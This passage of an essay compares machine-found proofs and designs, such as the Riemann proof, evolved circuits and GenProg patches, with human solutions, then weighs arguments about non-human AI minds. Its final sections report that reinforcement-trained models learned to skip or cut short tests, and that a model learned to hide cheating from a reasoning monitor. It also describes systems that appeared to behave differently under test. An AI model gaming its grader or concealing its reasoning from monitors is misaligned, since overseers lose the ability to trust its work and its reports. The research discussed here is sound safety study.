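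Machines have also become much better at simplifying proofs written by other machines. Jay reports that volunteers who tried to shorten the Riemann proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of it. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and a longer edition of 300,000 lines is meant for human readers. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact version proves exactly the same theorems. McCune's reduction of the Robbins proof to eight steps was a similar simplification on a much smaller scale.

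A computer-checked proof and a readable one don't always contain the same argument, though. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres summarises, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, someone who studies the written proof may learn an argument that the computer never checked.

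The fluid equations also provide the clearest example of a machine-assisted proof that people can explain. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster showed that a smoothly stirred ideal fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao (2026) called "a refreshing change" from AI-based communication. The construction repeatedly adds small, localised ripples to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates and becomes the background for the next one. The strategy came from the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable form.

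Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. A result about ideal fluids came first because it had a readable paper. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but its paper still needed work. The Riemann hypothesis proof came last. Alpöge was involved in all three, so the ranking probably reflects how much work people had put into the writing as well as how the AI had found the proofs.

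Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. The proof was rewritten as shorter code five days later, which suggests that this may be too pessimistic, although the shorter version is still code. The proof reminded the mathematician Kit Yates of Move 37, which the AlphaGo program played in a 2016 game of Go and experts at first took for a mistake (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The comparison suits the Unique Games proof better, because an expert identified a new construction in it, while nobody has yet identified a comparable step in the Riemann proof.

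Tao worries that a proof nobody has digested may do harm. Mathematicians value a problem like Navier–Stokes mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it, and in September Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He has since tried using AI to aid understanding instead. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to use it to explore why Siegel zeroes, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, cannot exist. He had sketched a proof of this the day before.

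## Why the answers differ from human ones, and when they do not

People understood some of these machine answers within weeks and have failed to explain others for decades. They had already found a few themselves. The table compares the main cases. A proof that passes a correct checker is valid everywhere, so the fourth column matters mainly for circuits, antennas and programs.

| Case | Non-human-like in | Have people explained it? | Does it hold outside its test? | Had people found it independently? |
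|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image triangle proof | Answer, slightly | Yes, at once | Valid proof | Yes, by about 320 AD |
| Robbins proof | Search, explanation | Partly | Valid proof | No |
| Wolfram's axiom | Search, answer, explanation | No | Valid proof | No |
| E1689 | Search, explanation at first | Yes, with a computer's help | Valid proof | No |
| Pythagorean triples | Search, explanation | The theorem, but not the number 7,825 | Valid proof | Not before 2026 |
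| Thompson's tone detector | Search, answer, explanation | All but the timing | Mostly | No |
| Layzell's evolved radio | Search, answer | Mostly | No, it needed outside signals | Not as an oscillator |
| NASA's ST5 antenna | Search, answer | Its behaviour, but not each bend | Yes, in chamber tests | No |
| Campbell's filter | Search | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1917 |
| Terms for finite algebras | Search, answer | Partly | Yes, for every input | Only far longer ones |
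| GenProg's patches | Search | Yes | Correct for 2 of 55 bugs | Novices also wrote patches that only fitted the tests |
| Unique Games proof | Answer, explanation | Partly | Valid proof | No |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Explanation | The analytic step only | Valid proof | No |

The antenna looks odd but works, while most of GenProg's bad patches only deleted functionality. The strangest answers were therefore not the ones that failed. The failures happened because the scores didn't measure part of the task, so they do little to explain why an answer looks alien.

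### Parts and the price of wiring

Thompson explained his circuit by saying that engineers have to divide a device into parts they can understand, and evolution does not. He never ran the same search with and without that restriction, but experiments on evolved neural networks come fairly close to that comparison. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), some networks evolved under a score for performance alone, and others under a score that also included a penalty for connections. The penalty made the networks more modular, meaning that they formed clusters with many connections inside and few between. These networks also performed better and adapted faster when the task changed. The results were similar whether the penalty depended on the length or number of connections. A different research group then found the same effect when optimising the architecture of computer chips.

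*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) used hierarchical tasks, with parts made of smaller parts. Networks evolved without a penalty for connections still did not become hierarchical, while those evolved with the penalty became both modular and hierarchical.

So a search does not produce modules just because the problem has them, which supports Thompson. But the modules in these experiments arose because wiring was penalized, not because anyone needed to understand them. The modular networks also performed better, so the engineers' habit of building in modules probably has benefits beyond making designs easier to understand.

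Campbell's filter appears to be an exception, because its rungs evolved without a penalty for connections. However, crossover can copy a whole rung, which may have had a similar effect.

### Short is not the same as readable

None of the scores or proof checkers in the table rewarded readability. The closest thing people have tried is rewarding brevity. *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (Pantsar, 2024) describes several searches for shorter proofs as attempts to find proofs that people will like, and explains why length is a crude measure. It can mean the number of lines, the number of symbols in each line, or the complexity of the links between lines, and it is unclear how to weigh these against each other. EQP's proof, for example, had few lines, but some were very long.

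Pantsar also considers Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A row of twenty b's has low complexity because "20 times b" describes it completely. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is not readable, but it is quite simple by this measure, since a solver and a 19-line program that generates the constraints are enough to reproduce it.

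Learning what an expression was for did help readers, as with the would-be zero in the Robbins proof. In 2024 Pantsar knew of no software that could recognise an interesting proof by itself. Language models can now rewrite proofs for readers, but they do this after the search, so it doesn't affect which proof the search finds.

Answers can be untidy when the search doesn't reward tidiness, but they don't have to be. Campbell's ladder is readable because good designs for simple filters happen to be easy to understand.

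### Concepts instead of symbols

Classic provers start from axioms and combine symbols, without the concepts and pictures that mathematicians use. Better notation makes little difference by itself, as Wolfram found when he named the common expressions in his proof. In *Top-down Automated Theorem Proving*, Larson and Van Cleemput (2023) propose giving programs the concepts of a subject and letting them look for intermediate statements that use those concepts. They would accept proofs with gaps and occasional mistakes, since published proofs have these too.

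Their example is Dirac's theorem, which concerns a network of n points (at least three) joined by lines. If every point has lines to at least n/2 others, some loop visits every point exactly once. The usual proof considers a longest path through the network:

1. The points on this path can also form a loop.
2. The loop contains every point. Otherwise a line would lead from the loop to a point outside it, and opening the loop at that place would give a longer path.

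A reader can draw both statements. A prover that starts from set theory would first have to translate "longest path" into statements about sets, and even then nothing in particular would direct its search toward longest paths. Larson and Van Cleemput offer this as a proposal, so it illustrates what a human-like proof contains but doesn't show that a program could find one.

### A prover that works like a mathematician

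Ganesalingam and Gowers did build such a program, for a small range of problems. It keeps a short list of what it knows and what it still has to prove, and changes the list step by step. One of its test problems is to show that if f is a continuous function and U is an open set, then the points that f sends into U also form an open set. (A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that belongs to the set.) In outline, the program does this:

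1. It expands the goal. Given a point x that f sends into U, it needs a distance δ such that f sends everything within δ of x into U.
2. Since f(x) is in U and U is open, everything within some distance η of f(x) is in U. The program then deletes the fact that U is open, because a person would consider it used up.
3. It postpones the choice of δ and works backwards. It is enough for f(y) to be within η of f(x) whenever y is within δ of x.
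4. Continuity means that such a δ exists, so the proof is complete.

The deletion in step 2 saves almost no time, but Ganesalingam and Gowers included it to model what mathematicians do. The program also never backtracks. At each step it performs the first operation that applies from an ordered list, and it stops when none does. It can therefore solve only what they call routine problems, those that an experienced person solves without a false start.

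In April 2013 they tested the results on readers of Gowers's blog. For each of five problems, the blog showed three proofs, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a graduate student. The students did not know what their proofs were for. Readers voted on which proof came from the program:

| Problem | Votes | Chose the program | Chose it and felt sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 50% | 21% |
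| 2 | 476 | 57% | 29% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 19% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 368 | 61% | 30% |

Readers could identify the program's proof to some extent, since they chose it most often on every problem and random guessing would be right only about 33% of the time. But on most of the problems, about half of them chose a student's proof or had no idea. On the third problem, 28% mistook the undergraduate's proof for the program's. The votes may not have been independent, because readers had discussed the polls. The program also ended every proof with "we are done", which may have helped readers identify it.

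Ganesalingam and Gowers spent three years on the problem-solving method and only ten days on the part that writes up the proofs. That part translates all the program's steps into sentences, in the same order. The proofs therefore seem to be readable mainly because of how the program searched. But the program differs from EQP in its vocabulary, its order of search and its short list of facts, so the trial can't show which difference mattered most. The program also proved nothing new, and one so restricted would not have solved the Robbins problem.

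The trial bears on why many mathematicians found ordinary provers unsatisfying. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, identify two complaints, that insight does not guide the search and that the finished proofs offer no insight. They think the complaints are probably related, because recognising an insightful proof takes insight. Ganesalingam and Gowers's program fits this view, since a more human search produced more human proofs. But the link can't be strict, because Delarivière and Van Kerkhove call the mirror-image proof ingenious even though Gelernter's program had no appreciation of it.

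### Physics, scale and imitation

Access to physical effects outside the designer's model explains much about Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, which behaved in ways that simulations failed to reproduce. It can't explain the antenna or the algebra terms, because the antenna search used only a simulator and the algebra search used only a multiplication table. Their results still don't look like anything a person would draw or write.

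Computers can also keep track of far more candidates than people can. Wolfram's prover kept a list of about a million lemmas, which is probably much of the reason its proof is so shapeless. But Thompson got one of the strangest objects in the table while keeping only 50 circuits at a time and running about 250,000 tests in all. The search behind the Pythagorean proof was huge, but it consisted of familiar steps.

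Researchers have tested the effect of imitation more directly in image recognition. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes an online game in which people highlighted the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. Neural networks often rely on other things, such as the background or a watermark. When training also pushed a network to rely on the parts people had highlighted, its decisions became more like human ones, and its internal activity better predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

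The ordinary networks had human examples too, since they learned from photographs that people had labelled. A label gives the right answer without showing how a person recognises the object, so a network can use the watermark instead. Something similar may be true of language models. They were trained on many finished proofs, which usually leave out how people found them, and the Unique Games proof uses familiar concepts in a way that an expert found bizarre.

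Imitation isn't necessary for a human-like answer either, because nobody showed Koza's program Campbell's patent.

### Do hard tasks force similar answers?

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, would expect matches with human inventions, such as Campbell's filter, if the task was demanding enough. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two systems that solve it are to be alike. They call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories, so those that succeed are more likely to resemble a primate's visual system.

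In the formula problem, for example, both x² + x + 1 and the longer formula fit all five data points, but a sixth point at x = 3 would rule out the longer one.

Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology and offer it as a heuristic. They expect similar solutions only from systems with similar tasks and resources, and they accept that some features of brains may be historical accidents.

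A test is "hard" in this sense if few solutions pass it, however difficult they are to find. The Robbins problem took about sixty years to solve, but a proof checker is an undemanding test because it accepts every valid proof, and any provable theorem has infinitely many. At least three proofs of the two-colour Pythagorean theorem are now known, and they have little in common. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect a machine's proof to look like a person's.

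It also assumes a limit on size. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a formal version for neural networks nearly as small as the task allows. They compare two networks loosely, by asking whether a linear formula can convert one's activity into the other's, and strictly, by asking whether individual units match. If two networks match loosely in two successive layers, the share of units in the earlier layer that match individually is at least m ÷ d, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number the task requires there. If the task requires 80 units, at least 80% must match in a layer of 100, but the guarantee falls to 8% in a layer of 1,000. They also prove that in minimal networks, a loose match at the last layer implies a loose match at all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks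 is probably inevitable.

Most of the searches in the table allowed solutions much larger than necessary. Evolved programs accumulate useless code, and provers tend to produce longer proofs than they need. The theorems don't cover programs or proofs, but by analogy one would expect little convergence in these searches. One would also expect more convergence among simple filters than among the complicated circuits and lenses that Koza's group evolved later, which is roughly what happened.

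*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out that fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike, because a few solutions can differ more from each other than many nearly identical ones do. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are the numbers from 1 to 10, and a harder task leaves only 1 and 10. The harder task has fewer solutions, but they are further apart on average. Finding out whether real tasks behave like this requires measurement.

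Linsley and colleagues found evidence against convergence. As image-recognition networks improved on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they at first also got better at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons. The trend reversed at about 70% accuracy, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' activity. A 2023 network that beat people on ImageNet predicted this activity only as well as a network from 2019.

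Cao and Yamins could reply that recognising internet photographs is not the task that shaped primate vision, and that today's networks are far from minimal. Both points seem fair, but they make the principle hard to test, because no result could count against it if a mismatch always means that the tasks or resources differed.

Two systems can produce identical output and still work differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose which images to breed from, and others came from standard training. The two groups were radically different inside. This is consistent with the contravariance principle, because drawing one picture is an undemanding task.

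The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity measures for the width and depth of the networks. Little evidence of overall convergence remained, although the models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the trend towards convergence, so the question is still open.

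*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike (similarity score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Shared design is a more likely reason for both results than the demands of solving the task, which cannot explain similarity between models that had failed at it or had not yet learned anything.

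### The results nobody retells

The table can't show how often machines produce strange answers, because it includes only cases that somebody found worth describing. The early program Logic Theorist is a typical example of this selection. Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw presented it in 1956, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Pantsar singles out its proof of theorem 2.85, which was more elegant than the original, while the other 37 proofs are seldom discussed. Newell and Simon submitted the proof of 2.85 to a journal, which rejected it.

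The Equational Theories Project is a useful corrective because it covered every question in its range. E1689 has an unreadable proof, but it is one of 1,496 laws that force all elements to be equal, and a single substitution shows why for more than half of them.

Choosing which results to list can also make machines seem more human-like than they are, since Koza's list includes only results that match or beat human work. Nobody has shown engineers a random sample of evolved designs and asked which ones they recognise.

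Where somebody did check every result, as Qi and colleagues did for GenProg's patches, the typical one was dull.

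## What the cases say about machine cognition and the prediction of AI

Dull results rarely appear in arguments about AI. People who argue that a future AI need not think as we do prefer examples like natural selection or the evolved radio, where a blind process found an answer that nobody expected. Their argument comes in several versions. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A mind is anything that is good at steering events towards a goal.
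2. There are enormously many ways to do that, and human minds are a tiny sample of them.
3. Some non-human ways already work. Natural selection, evolved circuits and theorem provers all reach goals by methods unlike ours.
4. Nothing pushes a new machine towards the human sample unless somebody models it on people.
5. So we should not expect an advanced AI to think like a person, or to want what people want.

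### Which examples people use

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argue along these lines in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model* (2012), a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. Their examples are natural selection, markets and AIXI, and they don't mention evolved circuits or theorem provers. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about its environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, although a rough approximation has handled several basic problems. Markets consist of people, but Yampolskiy and Fox point out that a market as a whole optimises something different from what any one participant wants.

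In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that people share a brain architecture, and that they share the enzyme ATP synthase even with plants and bacteria. Two AI designs need not have any such common inheritance, so they might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some of the resulting beetles laid eggs less well, some took longer to mature, and some became more inclined to eat larvae, whereas a person might have hoped for beetles that ate moderately. *Taking the AI's Perspective* concludes that the hypothesis of humane results from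 non-human optimisers "has been tested, and found wanting". One experiment on beetles is weak support for such a general conclusion, but the result is consistent with the record of GenProg, which often "fixed" a faulty feature by removing it, since both cannibalism and removal met the only criterion used for selection.

Nick Bostrom uses the evolved radio in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether software that merely searches for solutions would be safer than an agent with its own goals. He uses it to illustrate how a search can satisfy a criterion in a way its user never intended. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* calls this a passing reference and builds much more on it, including an AI that turns the whole planet into an oscillator. The article also says that the evolved signal was nearly indistinguishable from that of an engineer's oscillator, but the evolved signal's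 frequency fluctuated rapidly. The article leaves out the ten runs that produced genuine oscillators.

### Is a search procedure a mind?

One objection is that none of these things is a mind. Yampolskiy and Fox use "mind" to mean an optimising agent above some unspecified threshold. By that definition, the genetic algorithm in Thompson's experiment could count as a mind, because it kept improving its circuits. The finished tone detector could not, because it doesn't optimise anything. But the algorithm only copied and altered strings of bits. Most people would hesitate to call that a mind, and doing so would probably teach them little about minds.

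Yampolskiy and Fox can answer that the word doesn't matter. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. If a machine could harm us, we should care about what it does, whatever we call it. This is a good answer for conclusions about what machines do, but it doesn't help the argument above, which ends with a conclusion about how they think.

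The evidence for that second conclusion is weak even for today's AI, which is far more sophisticated than Thompson's algorithm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, argues that good performance alone does not justify attributing a mind to current systems, whether human-like or of some other kind. It adds that a truly non-human mind would be hard to detect, because the behaviour we normally use to recognise minds might be misleading.

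The cases in the table above show that a process can solve a hard problem without anything we would recognise as thought.

### How many possible minds are there?

The idea of a space of possible minds goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy (2014) starts from that paper in *The Universe of Minds*. He treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

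The number of possible agents grows quickly with the number of rounds. Suppose an agent receives one bit in each round and replies with one bit, and its reply can depend on everything it has received so far. Over three rounds, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different situations in which it may have to reply, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible agents. Over ten rounds, there are 2,046 situations, and the number of possible agents has 616 digits.

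Nearly all of these agents are useless, as Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge for agents in general. Counting programs also exaggerates the variety, because adding dead code to a program creates a new program that behaves the same way. Bloat in evolved formulas similarly produces different trees without producing different ways of thinking.

More importantly, we can't infer from the size of a space which part of it people will reach. Wolfram, for example, kept only a tiny fraction of the equations his program listed. Engineers likewise start from methods they know and keep what works, rather than picking AI designs at random from all possible programs. Yampolskiy himself later argued, in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, that evolutionary methods had not produced nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention, and he blamed the amount of computation they require. If blind search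 can't get far on its own, the programs we get will depend heavily on what people put in.

The size of the space does support a more modest point, made in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. "Every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind" and "no machine will think like a person" are both claims about all possible AIs, so both are risky.

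### People tinker, and the tools are narrow

People have long used some of the supposedly non-human methods, including trying things and keeping what works. Mathematicians split proofs into cases, and Łukasiewicz rearranged symbols until he found a shortest axiom. The ST5 antenna team described their own search as automated cut-and-try engineering. Minsky worked through his geometry "machine" by hand with a pencil.

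The difference is largely in scale and memory, but it can be big enough to matter. Yampolskiy and Fox mention that people usually can't follow more than about two levels of nested grammar, while computers can easily. One line of EQP's proof nests its negations six deep. A person can check such a line on paper but is unlikely to think of it.

It is also unclear how much anyone can learn about a general system from a narrow one. In 2014, MIRI compared the chess computer Deep Blue, which could handle any arrangement of pieces on the board, with a general AI, which would have to handle almost any environment. That environment would include its programmers, so a general AI might choose actions to influence what they believe, for instance by appearing safer than it is. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs appeared to do this when they slowed down during his test, but they had no model of Ofria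 or of the test.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue for a less sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and they see no principled way to weight those goals and environments to produce a single score. Even people do badly in the deep sea and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that a chess program or a circuit that distinguishes two tones is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

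Generality could help or hurt. A general system might understand that an oscillator shouldn't rely on the computer next to it, which Layzell's algorithm had no way to represent. But MIRI cites an older argument by Bostrom that a machine's goals could still reflect its programmers' mistakes after it understood exactly what they meant. We can't determine from the evolved circuits which of these would happen.

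### Whose goals were they?

The cases give the least support to the final step of the argument, which concerns the goals machines will have. A person chose the goal of every search in the table. Thompson wanted to separate two tones, McCune wanted a contradiction, and only the methods the searches found were odd. So one can accept that machines find strange methods and still deny that they will have strange goals.

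Yampolskiy and Fox write that artificial agents would by default have goals directed at others, because people would build them to serve human purposes. They warn that an AI could pursue one such goal to the detriment of everything else people value. They also expect most agents to share a few aims with us, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal.

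It is also too strong to claim, as Yampolskiy and Fox do in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, that a new mind will resemble ours "only if it is specifically based on the human model". Koza's rediscovery of Campbell's filter involved no copying, though it isn't a direct counterexample because the resemblance was between the answers, not between minds.

A weaker argument remains, and I expect most critics would accept it. A machine can succeed at a task without doing it the way humans do, so its success is no evidence that it does the task that way.

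### Predicting the result but not the route

Even if we can't assume that a machine works as we do, we might still be able to predict what it will achieve. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky predicts that Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster at chess, though he can't predict Kasparov's next move without playing as well as Kasparov. This is a real prediction because a huge number of possible final positions would refute it. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can be confident that a friend will drive them to the airport without being able to guess each turn.

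This kind of prediction requires different knowledge from forecasting the planets' motion. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough, and knows the city, but doesn't need to know the starting point or the route.

Readers of the essay objected that this isn't special to intelligence, since a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes. Another reader replied that someone who knows the chances of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up without thinking of any goal, but the odds of Kasparov's individual moves are no use to someone who doesn't know he is trying to win.

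A better objection uses a thermostat. If it is set to 20 °C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter who gave this example concluded that there is nothing mysterious here, and that control systems produce predictable results through unpredictable actions. This seems right, and it is useful for thinking about evolved circuits, because we can predict results from a system's goal without settling whether the system has a mind.

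### What an observer could have predicted about Thompson's circuit

Imagine that an engineer reads Thompson's plan before the first generation. The engineer knows the score, the chip and the algorithm.

| Question | Predictable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will the search succeed? | No, and many people thought the task was impossible | It did, by generation 4,100 |
| If so, will the two tones give different average voltages? | Yes, because the score measured this | They did |
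| Which tone will give the high voltage? | No, because the score ignored it | First one, then the other |
| Will temperature affect the timing? | Yes, because there was no clock | Small faults at 23.5 °C and 43 °C |
| Will the design look conventional? | No chance of it | It looked absurd to a digital designer |
| Will cells with no path to the output matter? | Hardly | Some did |
| Will it handle other frequencies? | No | It did, except in a band between the two tones |
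| How will it measure time? | No | Nobody fully knows |

The unconventional design was predictable because Thompson had arranged for it. Damn Interesting reports that he kept the number of cells small to ensure a novel solution. He had also removed the clock that any ordinary solution would need.

The comparison with Kasparov does not hold for the first row. Kasparov had a long record of wins, and the airport prediction likewise depends on a competent driver. Thompson's algorithm had no such record on this task, and his earlier attempts had failed. A person can know the exact goal of a search without knowing whether the search is strong enough to reach it. Still, by 1996 a person could have said a good deal about what success would look like.

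The table was compiled with hindsight, and it is easy to call a result predictable once it has happened. A fair test would need forecasts that engineers wrote down beforehand, but nobody seems to have asked for any.

### What to expect from a search with a score

*Taking the AI's Perspective* suggests that one can do better than guessing what an AI will do by asking how best to satisfy its goal if nothing else mattered. Its example is a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to build an AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to value people, since people produce science and art. But one could get even more simple explanations by building devices that turn a short starting number into a long, complicated-looking sequence and then reveal the starting number. Each device provides a puzzle with a simple answer, and millions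 of them would need far fewer resources than a civilisation. A person who thinks of this can't say what the AI will do, since it might find something better still, but can rule out valuing people as the best way to satisfy the goal.

Weimer's advice to check whether an empty program could pass the tests works much like that thought experiment. In the sorting example, this check would have let the experimenters predict the empty list.

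The record suggests one correction to the method of predicting a result by asking what would get the highest score. A search usually finds the passing answer it can reach most easily, which may not be the best one possible. GenProg deleted code because deletion was one edit away. Layzell's search arrived at a radio because he had rewarded amplifiers on the way to oscillators. Asking only about the highest score misses how much the result depends on where the search starts and which changes it can make.

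Three expectations therefore seem reasonable. If a search succeeds, its result will meet the test as written. The result will usually lack properties that the designer wanted but the test left out, unless they improve the score or arise as a by-product, as readability did with Campbell's filter. And the result is more likely to fail outside the conditions of the test than inside them. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018), describing Bird and Layzell's work, notes that an oscillator that relies on nearby noise may behave unpredictably in the field.

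These are tendencies, and Thompson's circuit did handle tones that it had never received. The expectation about outside conditions doesn't apply to valid proofs.

### Do language models belong on the same list?

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its attempts at tasks. The second stage makes the model partly task-oriented, but Thompson's experiments had no equivalent of the first.

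Yampolskiy and Fox expected some machines to start out human-like, but they were thinking of enhanced brains and computer copies of brains, and a model that has learned from text is neither. Critics of their view had already argued that learning matters more than wiring. *Feasibility of Creating Non-Human or Non-Sentient Machine Intelligence* describes a hypothetical clone of Einstein raised by animals in the wild. He would be nothing like Einstein, which suggests that language, knowledge and values make a mind human. If so, a machine that acquires them would be human to some degree.

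The example shows that a human brain needs culture to become an Einstein, but it doesn't show that culture would make any learner think like a human. Still, a commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* argues that people who expected human-like AI were better at predicting the success of brain-inspired neural networks and the need for long training. Yampolskiy also noted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that such networks do "unreasonably well" in the same areas as people.

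Present models give this side considerable support. They reason in ordinary sentences, and their proofs mostly use concepts that have names. They can also take account of a wish that is written in the prompt but missing from the score, which was impossible with a fitness function. They may still work differently from people inside. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* proposes that an AI works very much like a person only if it shares most of whatever generates human abilities, and presumes that we don't yet understand most of these sources. Traits such as being slow at arithmetic or enjoying a walk on the beach don't count for or against the likeness. By this standard, a fluent explanation does little to show that a model works like a person.

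AI systems also differ from people in their pattern of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes on the same kind of task. A language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without the other abilities that may accompany a high score in people. They conclude that testers can't infer general weakness from a silly mistake, or general strength from an excellent result on one kind of task.

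### When the grader becomes the fitness function

Reinforcement learning also has the old problem of incomplete scores. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks graded by automated tests. The model learned to make its programs quit before all the tests had run, or to skip the tests. GenProg had benefited from a similar flaw in its PHP tests.

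Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and he feared that measurable goals would gradually displace what people actually want. He also feared that training could produce systems that seek influence, and that people could eventually lose control of them. The older cases support the worry about measurement. For as long as people have run searches, some have found ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and nothing suggests that a more capable search would stop. The cases don't support the worry about losing control, which depends on how capable the models become and on whether systems that exploit their scoring would also seek power.

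Gaming a test is not particularly alien, either. Students do it, and so did the novice programmers whose patches fitted their tests too closely. If anything, a model trained on text about people who cheat has had more opportunity to learn it than GenProg did.

Changes in a model's written reasoning during training are a better candidate for something non-human. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes taking a model that had learned from text and rewarding it for correct final answers in a fixed layout, regardless of the reasoning in between. The model, R1-Zero, learned to go back over its own steps and correct them, as a careful student would, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

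*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler change in OpenAI's o3. The model reasoned in English but used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in senses that readers struggled to understand.

This is roughly what the earlier cases would lead us to expect. The models learned readable reasoning from human text, but the score didn't reward keeping it readable, and it began to become less so. It hasn't become completely unreadable, and both models are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about how today's models reason. DeepSeek responded by adding the missing requirement to the score, as the NASA team did when the antenna's orbit changed.

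That remedy works less well for honesty than for language. Baker and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning, and it caught much of the cheating because the model being monitored often wrote down what it was going to do. When they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to stop mentioning it and often kept cheating. Ofria had run into the same difficulty with his self-copying programs.
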